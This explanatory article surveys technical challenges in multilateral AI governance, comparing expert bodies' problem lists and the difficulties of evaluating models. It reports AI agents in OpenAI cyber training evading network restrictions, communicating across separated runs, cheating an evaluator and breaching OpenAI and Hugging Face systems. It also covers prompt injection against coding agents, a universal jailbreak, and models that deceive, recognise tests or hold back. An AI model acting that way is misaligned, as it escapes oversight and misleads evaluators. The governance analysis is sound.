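# Technical challenges for multilateral AI governance and how they are identified

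## What multilateral AI governance is and what counts as a technical challenge

Multilateral AI governance is joint work by several states, usually through an international body, to set or support rules for artificial intelligence. It includes scientific assessments, conferences, technical standards, joint testing and treaties. Most of it so far is voluntary.

The subject matters to many governments because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems and nearly every country uses them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, reported in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global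 South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. These countries' governments usually have to rely on tests run by others.

### How developers train, test and release a model

A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. Developers feed the model huge quantities of text and code and have it predict the next small piece, or token, of each passage. When a prediction is off, the training software adjusts the weights a little to make the right token more likely. After enough corrections, the model can continue almost any text fluently, but what it writes may not be accurate. The Panel points out that swapping one person's name for another in a true sentence can make it false without making it any less fluent.

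Developers then train the model further using examples that people have written or labelled, data generated by other software, and automatic feedback, such as whether a program the model wrote runs. Many recent models also use extra computation when answering, which lets them work through a problem in steps.

Developers do not program a model's abilities line by line and cannot simply read them off its weights, so they learn about them through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. According to the Panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share, apart from some disclosures that the law requires.

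The developer then chooses how to release the model. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Open weights help a country adapt a model to its own languages or keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. But the developer cannot see how people use the copies, recall them or stop someone from training the safeguards away. Companies sometimes restrict access further than in a usual closed release. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, to selected organisations.

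### What changes when the model acts

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools, with little or no human direction of each step. To build one, a developer places a model inside software that gives it a task, connects it to a browser or a command line, and lets it continue from step to step. An agent's mistake can directly cause damage, such as a deleted database, whereas a chatbot's mistake is bad text that a person may or may not act on.

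The Panel argues that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, environment and users. Some weaknesses only exist at that level. For example, attackers could get widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documentation and code that the agents read. Testing the model alone, without such material to read or the ability to run commands, would not have revealed this weakness.

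Agents also raise the problem of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes the main public example. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. In a passage reproduced in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel explains that more competence usually fixes an ordinary error but can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at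 reaching the wrong goal.

In its press release for that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents. The Panel is worried about loss of control, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

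### The bodies and what they can do

The international bodies that work on AI governance have very different powers. Some assess evidence, some give governments a place to talk, and some write standards.

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. UN News (2026) describes its role as scientific rather than regulatory, and its mandate leaves out military AI.
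- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance discusses. It is open to all UN member states and to accredited companies, universities and civil society groups, as Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* sets out. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has scheduled the next session for New York in May 2027.
- The International AI Safety Report assesses. More than 100 experts contribute to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel. According to PR Newswire's *International Report Maps AI Safety Landscape* (2026), its advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.
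- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, and writes guidance on testing. It was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members changed the name, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records. It has ten members, among them the United States, the European Union and Kenya. China is not one of them.
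- The AI summits, held so far at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, bring governments and companies together to discuss. Their declarations are political statements.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, assesses and discusses. It maintains a database of AI incidents and publishes principles that governments may follow.
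- The G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies, discusses, and can agree on voluntary codes.
- The standards bodies standardise. The main ones are the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, with the label SC 42. Following a standard is optional until a law or a contract demands it.

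None of them can impose a binding rule about AI on an unwilling state. A binding rule requires a legislature or a treaty that the state ratifies. European Union law, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Older international law also binds states, whether or not it mentions AI, and a post at Just Security argues that the governance of agents should build on it. Some governments want more, and on 21 September 2026 a group of 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, noted a call to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

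### What makes a challenge technical

A technical challenge is a question that must be answered through measurement, engineering or science before a rule can work. It differs from a dispute over values or interests, which evidence can inform but may not settle, because two governments with the same evidence may still want different things.

Most real proposals raise both political and technical questions. Take the rule "no model may help build a weapon". Governments would have to decide whether it covers rifles or only weapons of mass destruction, whether it applies to their own armed forces, and how much help is too much, since even ordinary chemistry teaching helps a little. Technical work cannot settle these questions, but once governments have settled them, someone has to test whether a particular model breaks the rule. An evaluator might give two similar groups of people a harmless stand-in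 for the dangerous task, let only one group use the model, and measure how much better that group does, a difference researchers call uplift. If no such test exists, or if its results are too noisy to interpret, the rule cannot work even if governments firmly support it.

Test results are often hard to interpret. In 2025, according to PR Newswire, several companies released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The results were inconclusive, so the companies themselves had to judge how much risk to accept.

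Two OpenAI releases in 2026 show what happens when either a test or the public authority to act on it is missing. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity concerns. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, observed that the White House had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. The delay was reportedly meant in part to give officials time to finish building their testing framework. The earlier GPT-5.5 was tested, but no public authority could act on the results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards across the board. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and decided on its own to release the model, although the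 institute could not properly test the final version.

People can honestly disagree about whether a problem is technical, and may misuse the label. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel turned the Hugging Face breach into a technical mystery when it was a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability law already offers a remedy. The objection is partly right. The Panel itself says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, and people already know how to isolate a network and protect credentials. When a company fails to use existing knowledge, the gap is in enforcement. But nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an agent is concealing what it is doing, and better cybersecurity would not provide one. The incident therefore involves both a technical challenge and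 a governance failure.

A shortage of money or trained staff is not a technical challenge in this sense either, though it can keep a country from using a solution that others have found.

### Why one state may not be enough

Many technical questions need no international body. A national medical regulator can assess an AI tool that reads scans, and the Panel notes that such task-specific systems fit within existing rules. Countries need a further reason to act together, and there are three good candidates.

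Harm from AI may cross borders. Once open weights are on the internet, a ban in one country does little about copies in others, and an agent with network access can reach computers in any country. The Hugging Face breach is direct evidence only that a failure can spread from one company to another, but the same mechanism could work across a national border. The Panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a reason to pool reports even when each incident stays within one country.

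Test results may have to be comparable between countries. The same model is on sale in dozens of countries, few of which can test it themselves. The others can use another country's result only if they know what it means. Two teams can get different scores from the same model if they allow it different amounts of computation or mark its answers differently. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists such settings and scoring criteria among the topics that the network's first guidance document covers.

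Finally, each state may need proof that the others comply. A government that slows its own developers takes a risk if its rivals secretly carry on, so it may refuse to promise anything unless it can check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the main uses of such checks as detecting violations, deterring them and letting parties demonstrate compliance. This is the most demanding of the three reasons because it requires methods that work between parties who do not trust each other.

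### Two meanings of "verification"

Official texts use "verification" for two different activities, and confusing them can harm a negotiation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses it to mean that one party can attest to the actions of another. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, uses it the same way in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), with arms control and climate agreements as the models. But the Panel defines "AI verification" as assessing whether AI systems function as intended, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise uses the word for checking that a system works as specified.

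The terms are clearer if "verification" means checking that a state or developer is keeping a commitment, and "assurance" means evidence that an AI system behaves as intended. If states agreed to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors might confirm that a country had declared all of its runs and still know nothing about whether the resulting models deceive their users. A developer might also have excellent evidence that a model behaves well without having declared the training run that produced it.

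An agreement that requires testing needs both verification and assurance. Verification means checking that the developer ran the test on the model it later released and reported the true score. Assurance means establishing whether a good score shows what it is meant to show. A promise to deploy only controllable agents would be hard to verify today, because ensuring that agents stay controllable is, in the Panel's judgement, an unsolved problem, and inspectors would have no agreed evidence to look for. Promises about conduct are easier to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and location of computing power, and compliance with testing protocols, among the things that parties could verify now or in the near future.

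## How expert bodies choose the problems

Governments that want to know which technical problems of AI need joint work usually start from a list that experts have drawn up. Three such lists came out in 2026: the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*, the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that scientists wrote around a meeting in Singapore. The experts behind them were selected in different ways, worked under different rules and had to leave out different subjects, which explains much of what each list includes and omits.

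### Who appoints the experts

The UN Panel had the most formal process for selecting members. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people. He had to balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and to consider government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not serve, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

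The Assembly then approved all 40 names in a single vote in February 2026, by 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, from Canada, shares the post with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

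The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for the text and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Governments take part by nominating advisers. The original advisory panel had representatives of the UN, the European Union and the 30 nations invited to Bletchley, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar range of nominating countries and organisations, including China but not the United States. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works, provide the secretariat.

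*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. A steering committee of 14 guided the text, and the contributors were the more than 100 people from 13 countries who took part. No assembly or group of governments appointed the committee or the contributors. The contributors included staff of government safety institutes and of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all speaking for themselves and not for their employers.

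### What evidence they use

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may only synthesise and analyse existing research, so it does not run its own tests of AI models. It can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its members had about three months to write their first report, and they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. UN staff helped draft and edit the report, and answered to the Panel on its content. The Panel calls the report preliminary and planned to consult more widely after publishing it.

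The International AI Safety Report also synthesises existing research, but more people review its drafts. Outside specialists comment on early versions. The writers then send a combined draft to the government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Reviewers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Their involvement helps catch factual errors and also gives the companies a chance to argue for gentler wording, though the writers decide which comments to accept.

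The Singapore Consensus lists proposals for research. The organisers collected these from the International AI Safety Report and other recent agendas, circulated a draft to the steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds. A problem can be included because experts think it matters and nobody understands it yet, which is a lower standard than a scientific finding has to meet.

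### What happens when the experts disagree

The UN Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa told reporters that the Panel had been deliberately cautious and had required broad scientific agreement before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But the report does not explain how much agreement counts as broad, or how the Panel treats a view that a quarter of its members hold.

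The gap goes back to the Panel's founding. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution without rules of procedure. In his remarks to the Panel's first meeting, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres left the members to establish their own working methods and priorities within a few months.

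The International AI Safety Report gives its writing team full discretion, so an adviser can object to a passage but cannot block it. The trade-off is that the text does not commit any of the governments that supported it. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, keeps the points on which its participants broadly agree, and it has no procedure for recording dissent.

### What they may not do

The General Assembly wants the UN Panel's work to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may report that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, but it may not tell governments to license those companies. The difference between reporting and prescribing is small in practice. For example, the Panel's report calls a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers "one promising option", which is close to a recommendation.

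Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI and make no specific policy recommendations. The Singapore Consensus covers only technical safety research and excludes policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

The heaviest restriction is on the UN Panel, which may not deal with AI for military purposes.

### The three lists compared

The table shows which of the field's problems each body names. It separates assurance, which concerns how a system behaves, from verification, which concerns commitments.

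| Problem | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of AI agents | Yes | Yes, under loss of control | Yes, with a companion report on agents |
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological misuse | As a gap in the evidence, and only for non-state actors | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance | Yes, as "AI verification" | In part, under reliability and safeguards | Yes |
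| Verification | In passing | No heading of its own | Yes, including hardware that could prove compliance |
| Synthetic media and provenance | Yes | Yes, for harmful content | Yes, for marking and detection |
| Languages | Yes, at length | No heading of its own | In passing, as a need for multilingual tests |
| Environment | Yes | Dropped after the 2025 edition | No |

All three lists name evaluation, control and cyber misuse. Their agreement is better evidence than one list alone, but the lists are not independent, because the bodies share people and sources. Bengio also sits on the Singapore steering committee, so he has a leading role in all three bodies. Two more members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and three other senior advisers are on the Singapore steering committee. The Singapore draft started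 partly from the International AI Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma.

Some of the disagreements in the table arise because the bodies have different remits. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. Because the work was divided in this way, the narrower scope does not mean that experts had stopped worrying about the environment.

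Verification is prominent only in the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors looked for what they call areas of mutual interest. These are problems that rival companies or countries can work on together with little competitive loss, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. This is a sensible way to find cooperation that could start soon. But it favours problems where sharing gives away little advantage, and some of the problems that most need an agreement may require rivals to give up more.

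The UN Panel and the Singapore contributors differ most sharply in how they describe biological misuse. In July 2026, the Panel wrote that the extent of the risk "remain[s] poorly understood", while the Singapore contributors warned that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within months or years. The statements are compatible, since a poorly understood risk may also be near, but a minister who read only the Panel's would feel much less urgency than one who read only the Singapore warning.

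### Why it is hard to mark where media came from

Synthetic media are images, sound, video or text that AI generates, and provenance is the record of where an item came from. A developer can mark provenance by hiding a signal, called a watermark, in the output or by attaching a label, called metadata, to the file. Marking is hard because it depends on the cooperation of everyone who makes or handles the item. A screenshot removes the label, heavy editing can damage the watermark, and someone running an open-weight model can turn the marking off. A missing mark therefore doesn't show whether an item is real, since it may be a real photograph or a fake from a tool that does not mark its output.

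Accepting a fake as genuine and rejecting genuine material as fake are both harmful. The UN Panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes, or fabricated likenesses, of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It also describes the "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

Marking AI-generated content needs international work because the platform that shows a video has to be able to read the mark, and it is often in a different country from the company whose model made the video. The Singapore contributors, discussing image-based abuse, judge that the science is comparatively mature and that the main barriers are standardisation and adoption, which would make provenance only partly a research problem. A common format would help with material from cooperative users, but nobody has a way to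 make other users apply it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

This assessment takes time, and AI changes while the experts write. Both the UN Panel and Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. The Panel describes it as a choice between making large decisions now on insufficient evidence and waiting until it may be too late to intervene. Bengio and colleagues put more emphasis on the risk that a government acting early will entrench a measure that does not work.

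An AI assessment that took as long as a climate assessment would describe systems that nobody used any more. Oweke notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known model for these expert bodies, takes six to seven years over each assessment cycle. In AI, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

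The UN Panel reports every year and publishes thematic briefs in between to get findings out faster. Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel issued its first brief, on loss of control, as an advance unedited version, according to its press release. Governments can also ease the trade-off between speed and care by starting with measures that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and monitoring after release. Even if such a measure turns out to be unnecessary, governments lose little by trying it and can use the evidence it produces.

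The Panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies;
- what AI will do to jobs, where studies point in different directions: young American workers in exposed occupations saw a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect;
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemistry and biology;
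- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, for which there is no standard way of measuring and reporting;
- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware;
- whether governance instruments work, since more than 40 types exist and few of them measure their results;
- how conversations between individuals and AI systems add up to effects on a society.

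Control of agents is missing from this list, although the Panel considers it unsolved. Researchers do not know what is happening to jobs, and an international body can help by pooling data or agreeing on a unit of measurement. But researchers already have good evidence that reliable methods for controlling agents are lacking. Inventing those methods requires research money and access to models, and more reports on the state of the problem will not produce them.

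### The military exclusion and the talks on autonomous weapons

The military exclusion also applies to the Global Dialogue. The Panel reads it as ruling out autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemistry and biology. The exclusion therefore depends on who uses the technology, even when the capability is the same. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous can explain it to a terrorist or to an army laboratory, and an evaluator would test both cases in much the same way, but the Panel can examine only the terrorist case.

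States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Some of these weapons do not use AI, but the technical worry is close to the one about AI agents, because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that users have difficulty predicting and limiting what such weapons do.

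The talks advanced in 2026, but more slowly than most participants wanted. On 4 September a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), the report contains elements for a possible international instrument but leaves the instrument's legal form open. The parties' five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine, which is at war, among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

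The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

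The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block what the other 127 want. Before the meeting, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributed years of stalemate largely to states that had used the rule to block progress, and InfoCom reports that some observers want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. That would be faster, but it might produce a treaty without the main arms producers. Consensus is less restrictive in the UN Panel, where 40 individuals apply it as a threshold for findings and no government can veto the text.

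### Objections to the method

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, make the fullest criticism of the UN Panel's procedure in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They object that outsiders cannot check whether the members are biased, though they do not accuse them of it.

Part of the complaint is that consensus hides minority views. The Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement, but Tucker and colleagues argue that it played down the disagreement. They want it to present competing positions side by side and state how confident it is in each. The Panel does something like this in places, such as when it sets out economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. But those are disagreements among the researchers it cites, and the critics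 are right that the report doesn't show where the Panel's 40 members disagreed.

Before governments settled the Panel's form, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an alternative that included notes of dissenting opinions and a two-thirds vote if an advisory council could not agree on the final report. The council could also have amended the wording by a two-thirds vote, partly to win political support, so the plan would have increased openness but also created a new way to apply pressure. Consensus has one clear advantage, which is that a government will struggle to dismiss a finding as a rival's propaganda when Chinese, American, Russian and Iranian experts all broadly accept it. But consensus also tends to produce a short, cautious list of problems, so a problem's absence from the list is poor evidence that it is small.

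Another objection is that a list of problems built on existing research will tend to miss those that first appear in settings researchers have studied less. The Panel itself says that research on AI's impacts is concentrated in high-income, English-language settings, and that economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages, which safeguards against misuse may not be built to catch. Having members from 37 countries helps the Panel notice such cases, but it does not fill the gaps in the research.

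Much of the evidence on capabilities comes from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues find it inconsistent that the Panel warns about companies assessing themselves and then relies on their figures. For example, the Panel says that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing a blog post by Google's chief executive. The best reply is that developers often have the only data, and leaving it out would create serious gaps in the report. Developers' claims also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Anthropic reported that a model had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, whose code anyone can inspect, but outsiders have no similar way to check a company's figure for its internal use of AI. The Panel could answer much of the objection by marking which of its claims have been independently confirmed.

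Politics can also enter through appointments. When the Assembly voted, the United States called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and said the Russian nominee might have a conflict of interest because of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give amounts or conditions. They also note that it has not published members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database.

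The Panel has some protection against government influence. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over what went into the report. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke recalls that developing countries had asked for more government involvement in the Panel and that richer countries firmly opposed it. Such involvement makes governments more likely to use a report but outsiders less likely to believe it.

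The critics have so far shown that influence is possible, and they say they have no evidence of capture. Publishing the declarations and the rules for handling disagreement would be easy and would settle much of the argument. The United Kingdom asked for the rules on the day of the appointments. Publication would not settle the American objection to the UN having such a role at all. That objection matters for what happens to the list because American companies build many of the most capable models.

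Tucker and colleagues also ask why the Panel gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. The report does cover languages, children's safety and discrimination, so their question is about emphasis. The Panel says it focuses on some of the most pressing issues but does not explain how it ranked them. The Singapore contributors likewise give no scoring method for the directions that experts "judge most urgent". The order and prominence of items on these lists are therefore best read as informed opinion.

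### A checklist for judging an identified problem

These questions can be put to any entry on a list of global AI challenges.

- Is it a technical question yet? Nobody can test "make AI fair" until someone decides what to measure.
- Why can one country not deal with it alone? The entry should give a specific reason.
- Is knowledge missing, or are people failing to use what they already know? Research will not fix a problem of adoption.
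- Who produced the evidence, and where? A developer's figure needs outside confirmation, and a finding from rich English-speaking countries may not hold elsewhere.
- What was the body not allowed to consider? The UN Panel's silence on military AI reflects its mandate.
- Could a member who disagreed have left a trace in the text?
- Do experts with different members and different sources reach the same conclusion?
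- What result would show that someone had solved it? If nobody can describe one, the problem needs more work before governments negotiate over it.

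## Finding out what a model can do

Evaluation is on all three of the 2026 lists, and most of the other problems depend on it, because a government cannot limit an ability that nobody can measure. If a model breaks into a practice network, evaluators know that it can break into similar networks. They learn much less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little computation, or it may have held back. Regulators usually want to know that a model cannot do something dangerous, which is harder to establish.

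The UN Panel gives six reasons measurement is falling behind: developers hold most of the information, test answers leak into training data, models become too capable for the tests, models deceive, models recognise when they are being tested, and agents are too complicated for existing methods.

### Developers know more than outsiders

A developer can see its model's training data, early test results and use inside the company, while outsiders mostly see what the developer chooses to share. A sign of this problem is a conclusion about the model that nobody outside the company can trace back to its evidence.

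Even when a developer cooperates with outside evaluators, readers of their report may be unable to check most of the reasons for its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

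Private evidence can matter a great deal. METR had access to it for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The terms of access matter too. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and readers can weigh the review properly because METR disclosed the terms. Giving evaluators deeper access without exposing a company's secrets is a separate technical problem.

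### Leaked answers

A model's training text can include test questions and their solutions. A model that has memorised the solutions can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unseen problems of some type and has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on a test. It gets those questions right, plus 60% of the rest, and scores 72%.

To detect a leak, evaluators write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops. In this example it should fall to about 60%. But a small test may be inconclusive. With 100 questions in each version, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 points about 7% of the time.

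Many evaluators now keep their questions private. When METR tests an open-weight model on another company's servers, for example, it has to find a host that will retain none of the data, because its tasks could otherwise end up in someone's training set.

### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark, or standardised test, saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. The UN Panel reports that the best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once the top score on a benchmark reaches 95%, only five points remain to distinguish later models, and faulty questions may account for some of those. Evaluators notice saturation when new models do better at other work but score barely higher on the benchmark.

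Grading tasks by how long they take people avoids a fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for tasks that are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve, which has the form

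p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent has an even chance of success.

People often misread the horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

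This scale has no maximum, but evaluators can still run out of hard tasks. They need some tasks that a model fails in order to find the point where it starts to fail. If it completes nearly all the longest ones, a horizon of 20 hours may fit the data about as well as one of 60. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31.

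The larger set narrowed the error bars only briefly. By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis also affected the estimates more than before. When METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake in March, some recent models' estimated horizons fell by as much as 20%, while older models' changed less. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

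METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. It reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6months, compared with the four to seven months the UN Panel had cited in July.

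Measuring what models can do is getting harder, partly because testing people on long tasks takes so many hours of skilled work. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours. Models also now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on coding and optimisation, so human performance is less useful for comparison.

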